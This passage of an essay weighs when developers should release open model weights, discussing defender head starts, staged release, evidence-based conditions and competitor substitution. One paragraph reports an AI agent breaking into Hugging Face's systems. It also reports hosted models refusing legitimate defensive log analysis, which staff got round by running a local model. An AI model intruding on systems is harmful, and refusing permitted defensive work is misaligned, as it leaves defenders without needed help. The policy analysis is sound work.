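Commey's baseline has *μ* = 2.5, so defenders take just under five months on average. With *λ* = 0.95 and a one-year window, the probability is 0.725 × 0.968, or about 0.70. A longer window would add little, since even an unlimited one would succeed only 72% of the time. A three-week window, about the time between news of GLM-5.3's early access and its public release, would succeed about 13% of the time at these rates.

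The result is much worse if defenders are slow. In another of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, and a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time. Biological defences might well take longer. If they took three years on average and attackers found substitutes at the baseline rate, a one-year window would succeed 19% of the time and an unlimited one 26%.

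*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race over software flaws in more detail. In each weekly round, the defender can try to find a flaw, build a patch, test it or ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install the patch. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and write a working exploit, and can also work out an exploit from a shipped patch.

A better model doesn't help the defender much if the attacker gets it at the same time, because the defender has more steps to complete. When Landolt and colleagues moved both sides from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per round, while the defender's losses barely changed. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender first returned attacks to 0.27 per round. The best head start was 24 weeks.

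That figure is only a rough guide. It assumes two flaws, and with one flaw the best head start was 12 weeks. The success rates came from a panel of AI-simulated experts. In trials that varied those estimates within the panel's range of disagreement, some head start remained the best choice 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the models compared. The case for a head start is therefore stronger than the case for any particular length.

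The attacker in this game also stays one model behind for the whole window, however long it lasts. In reality, open models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so attackers might catch up in less than 168 days.

Some evidence suggests that defenders can make use of the time before a model's public release. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. The same amount of time would be much less useful to organisations that are slow to install patches.

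Defenders should probably get this early access through the developer's servers rather than by downloading the weights. Commey's calculation doesn't account for leaks from the selected group, but just one leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA, would end the group's exclusive access.

### Five ways to set the date

A developer has several choices besides releasing the weights today or keeping them for good.

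| Option | When the weights come out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | Today | Nobody can reverse it |
| Fixed delay | On an announced date | The date may arrive before anyone has prepared |
| Staged access | After a period of limited access | The early stages may reveal too little |
| Release tied to evidence of defences | Once named defences are working | The wait has no natural end if nobody builds them |
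| No release | Never | Users never get the benefits of holding the weights |

GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is the best-known example of a staged release. In 2019 OpenAI published four versions in order of size, starting in February with the smallest, which had 124 million weights. The largest, with 1.5 billion, came out in November, 264 days after the company announced the model. Meanwhile, outside partners studied how the model might be misused. In August OpenAI said that the partners' findings, or malicious use of the version it had just published, could still change its plan to release the largest one.

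One partner then found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI released the largest version anyway, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also noted that readers rated the largest version's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72.

OpenAI showed with GPT-2 that a company can announce a staged release and keep to it for nine months. It is much less clear whether the delay prevented any harm, since GPT-2 never proved very dangerous. When a company releases a model in order of size, outsiders can test only the smaller versions before the final stage. A policy like Thinking Machines', which widens access to the same model step by step, lets them test the model that will eventually be released. Those steps have to last long enough for testers to learn something useful. Kimi K3 was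 available as a hosted model for only 11 days before Moonshot AI published its weights.

If release depended on evidence, the developer would wait until defences were ready rather than until a set date. Özcan and colleagues propose opening models only when there is credible evidence that people can effectively reduce the risks. Commey suggests concrete milestones for a defender-first window, such as tested patches, protected systems and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise install the fixes.

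Much of that evidence doesn't exist yet. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes AI-discovered software flaws to the people who can fix them. According to Commey, the White House said in the announcement that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking reports, but gave no figures for how quickly the flaws were fixed. A developer would need figures like these to decide when a window should close.

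A release condition based only on defences can also delay a model for too long. In the earlier example, defences take five years but a substitute appears in two, so the last three years of waiting would achieve nothing. A better condition would allow release once the defences work or an equally dangerous open model is public. The developer should also set a date to review the decision, in case nobody has made progress on the defences.

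For hacking, the best of these options seems to be giving defenders access first and releasing the weights once there is evidence that patches have been installed, because defenders can finish much of the work in months. A head start of a few months would do little against a biological hazard. A developer that can't filter the hazardous biological knowledge out of the model may have to withhold the weights until a substitute or a real defence exists, which could take years.

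### The case for releasing early

The main security argument for early release is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter also signed by Microsoft and Meta, among others, accepts that developers lose control of released weights. But it argues that open models let many teams find and repair flaws, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not.

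Hugging Face, which had signed the letter, had recently needed an open model itself. In July 2026 it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with other companies' hosted models, but these refused because the records contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private.

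This incident is a good example of a safeguard obstructing defenders, but it is only one case, and it doesn't show that every new model must be released publicly. Commey suggests that emergency responders could keep a vetted private copy, or that hosting companies could give them a mode with fewer refusals.

Delaying release also postpones research that could lead to better safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that some work on how models function, and on how to make them safe, requires direct access to the weights.

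Delaying a release also has economic costs. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. For example, a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company may have to wait for a model it can run itself. The exposure formula leaves out all of these losses, so a delay that reduces exposure can still do more harm than good.

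### The case for waiting

A developer can delay releasing a model, but it can't take the weights back after release. New information is therefore more valuable before release than after it, although nobody can recover the benefits lost while waiting. Within five months, researchers broke three of the six defences discussed earlier. A developer relying on a new safeguard could learn a lot from a similar wait, provided that it let outsiders attack the method.

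Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by strengthening essential services against hacking or stockpiling protective equipment. Toner favours modest delays that lengthen the buffer but thinks trying to stop the spread indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive, because the cost of reproducing a given capability falls so quickly.

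Delaying a release has little value unless people use the time to prepare. If hospitals leave their software unpatched for an extra year, the delay only postpones the danger by a year. Governments and other organisations would have to do most of the preparation, which is another reason for a developer to ask for evidence of progress rather than rely on a date.

In its reply to the open letter, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it disputes the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. It is especially concerned that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take several years even in the best case. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

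The companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Commey warns that a company's preferred policy is a poor guide to what is best for everyone else, because restricting release protects a hosting company's revenue and open release can help a company set an industry standard. Anthropic is still right that the best policy may differ between biology and hacking, and the letter's argument about defenders is much more convincing for hacking than for biology.

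### Would someone else publish it anyway?

A developer has less reason to delay a release if a competitor will soon publish a similar model. If an equally dangerous model is already available without protection, *s* in the exposure formula is zero and a delay prevents nothing. If one will appear in three months, waiting a year is no better than waiting three months.

If OpenAI had waited a year to release gpt-oss, it seems attackers would have had similar models anyway. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

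But *s* depends partly on what other developers decide, and they may be making the same argument. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Most of these provisions concern the protections around a model, but the same reasoning applies to releasing weights. Williams and colleagues warn that one company with weak protections could lead many others to lower theirs at once.

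The exposure formula has the same weakness. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, neither has an effective safeguard, and defences will be ready in five years. One releases today because it expects the other to release in a year, so by the formula it adds one year of exposure. The other releases a year later and adds none, because a substitute already exists. People are exposed for all five years, but the two calculations add up to only one. If both developers had waited three years, the exposure would have lasted two years.

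*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using earlier open releases to justify later ones, calling this a "slippery slope". But a strict ban on such comparisons would prevent the release of models that add nothing to what attackers already have.

GPT-2 offers some evidence that one developer's restraint can influence others. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, but nobody had publicly released a full-size version. Teams at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted similar staged releases, and AI21 Labs had published only a version about as large as those already public. The effect didn't last, since other developers had released larger models by November. Capable developers are also far more numerous now, in more countries and with more money at stake, so similar restraint would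 be harder to sustain.

The objection that attackers could use a substitute model is strongest when the substitute is already public and testers have compared the two models with their safeguards removed. It is much weaker when the substitute's release is only predicted. A developer that expects a competitor to publish one in three months can wait to find out whether it does. If the competitor publishes, the developer has delayed its own release by three months. Otherwise, it has avoided creating the danger itself.

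A coordinated delay could achieve more, because it would also postpone comparable models from other developers. Anthropic says its proposed tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because that is in its own interest. Without such an agreement, a delay by one developer gains at most the time until the next comparable release, which was about two to four months for the best open models of 2025 and early 2026.
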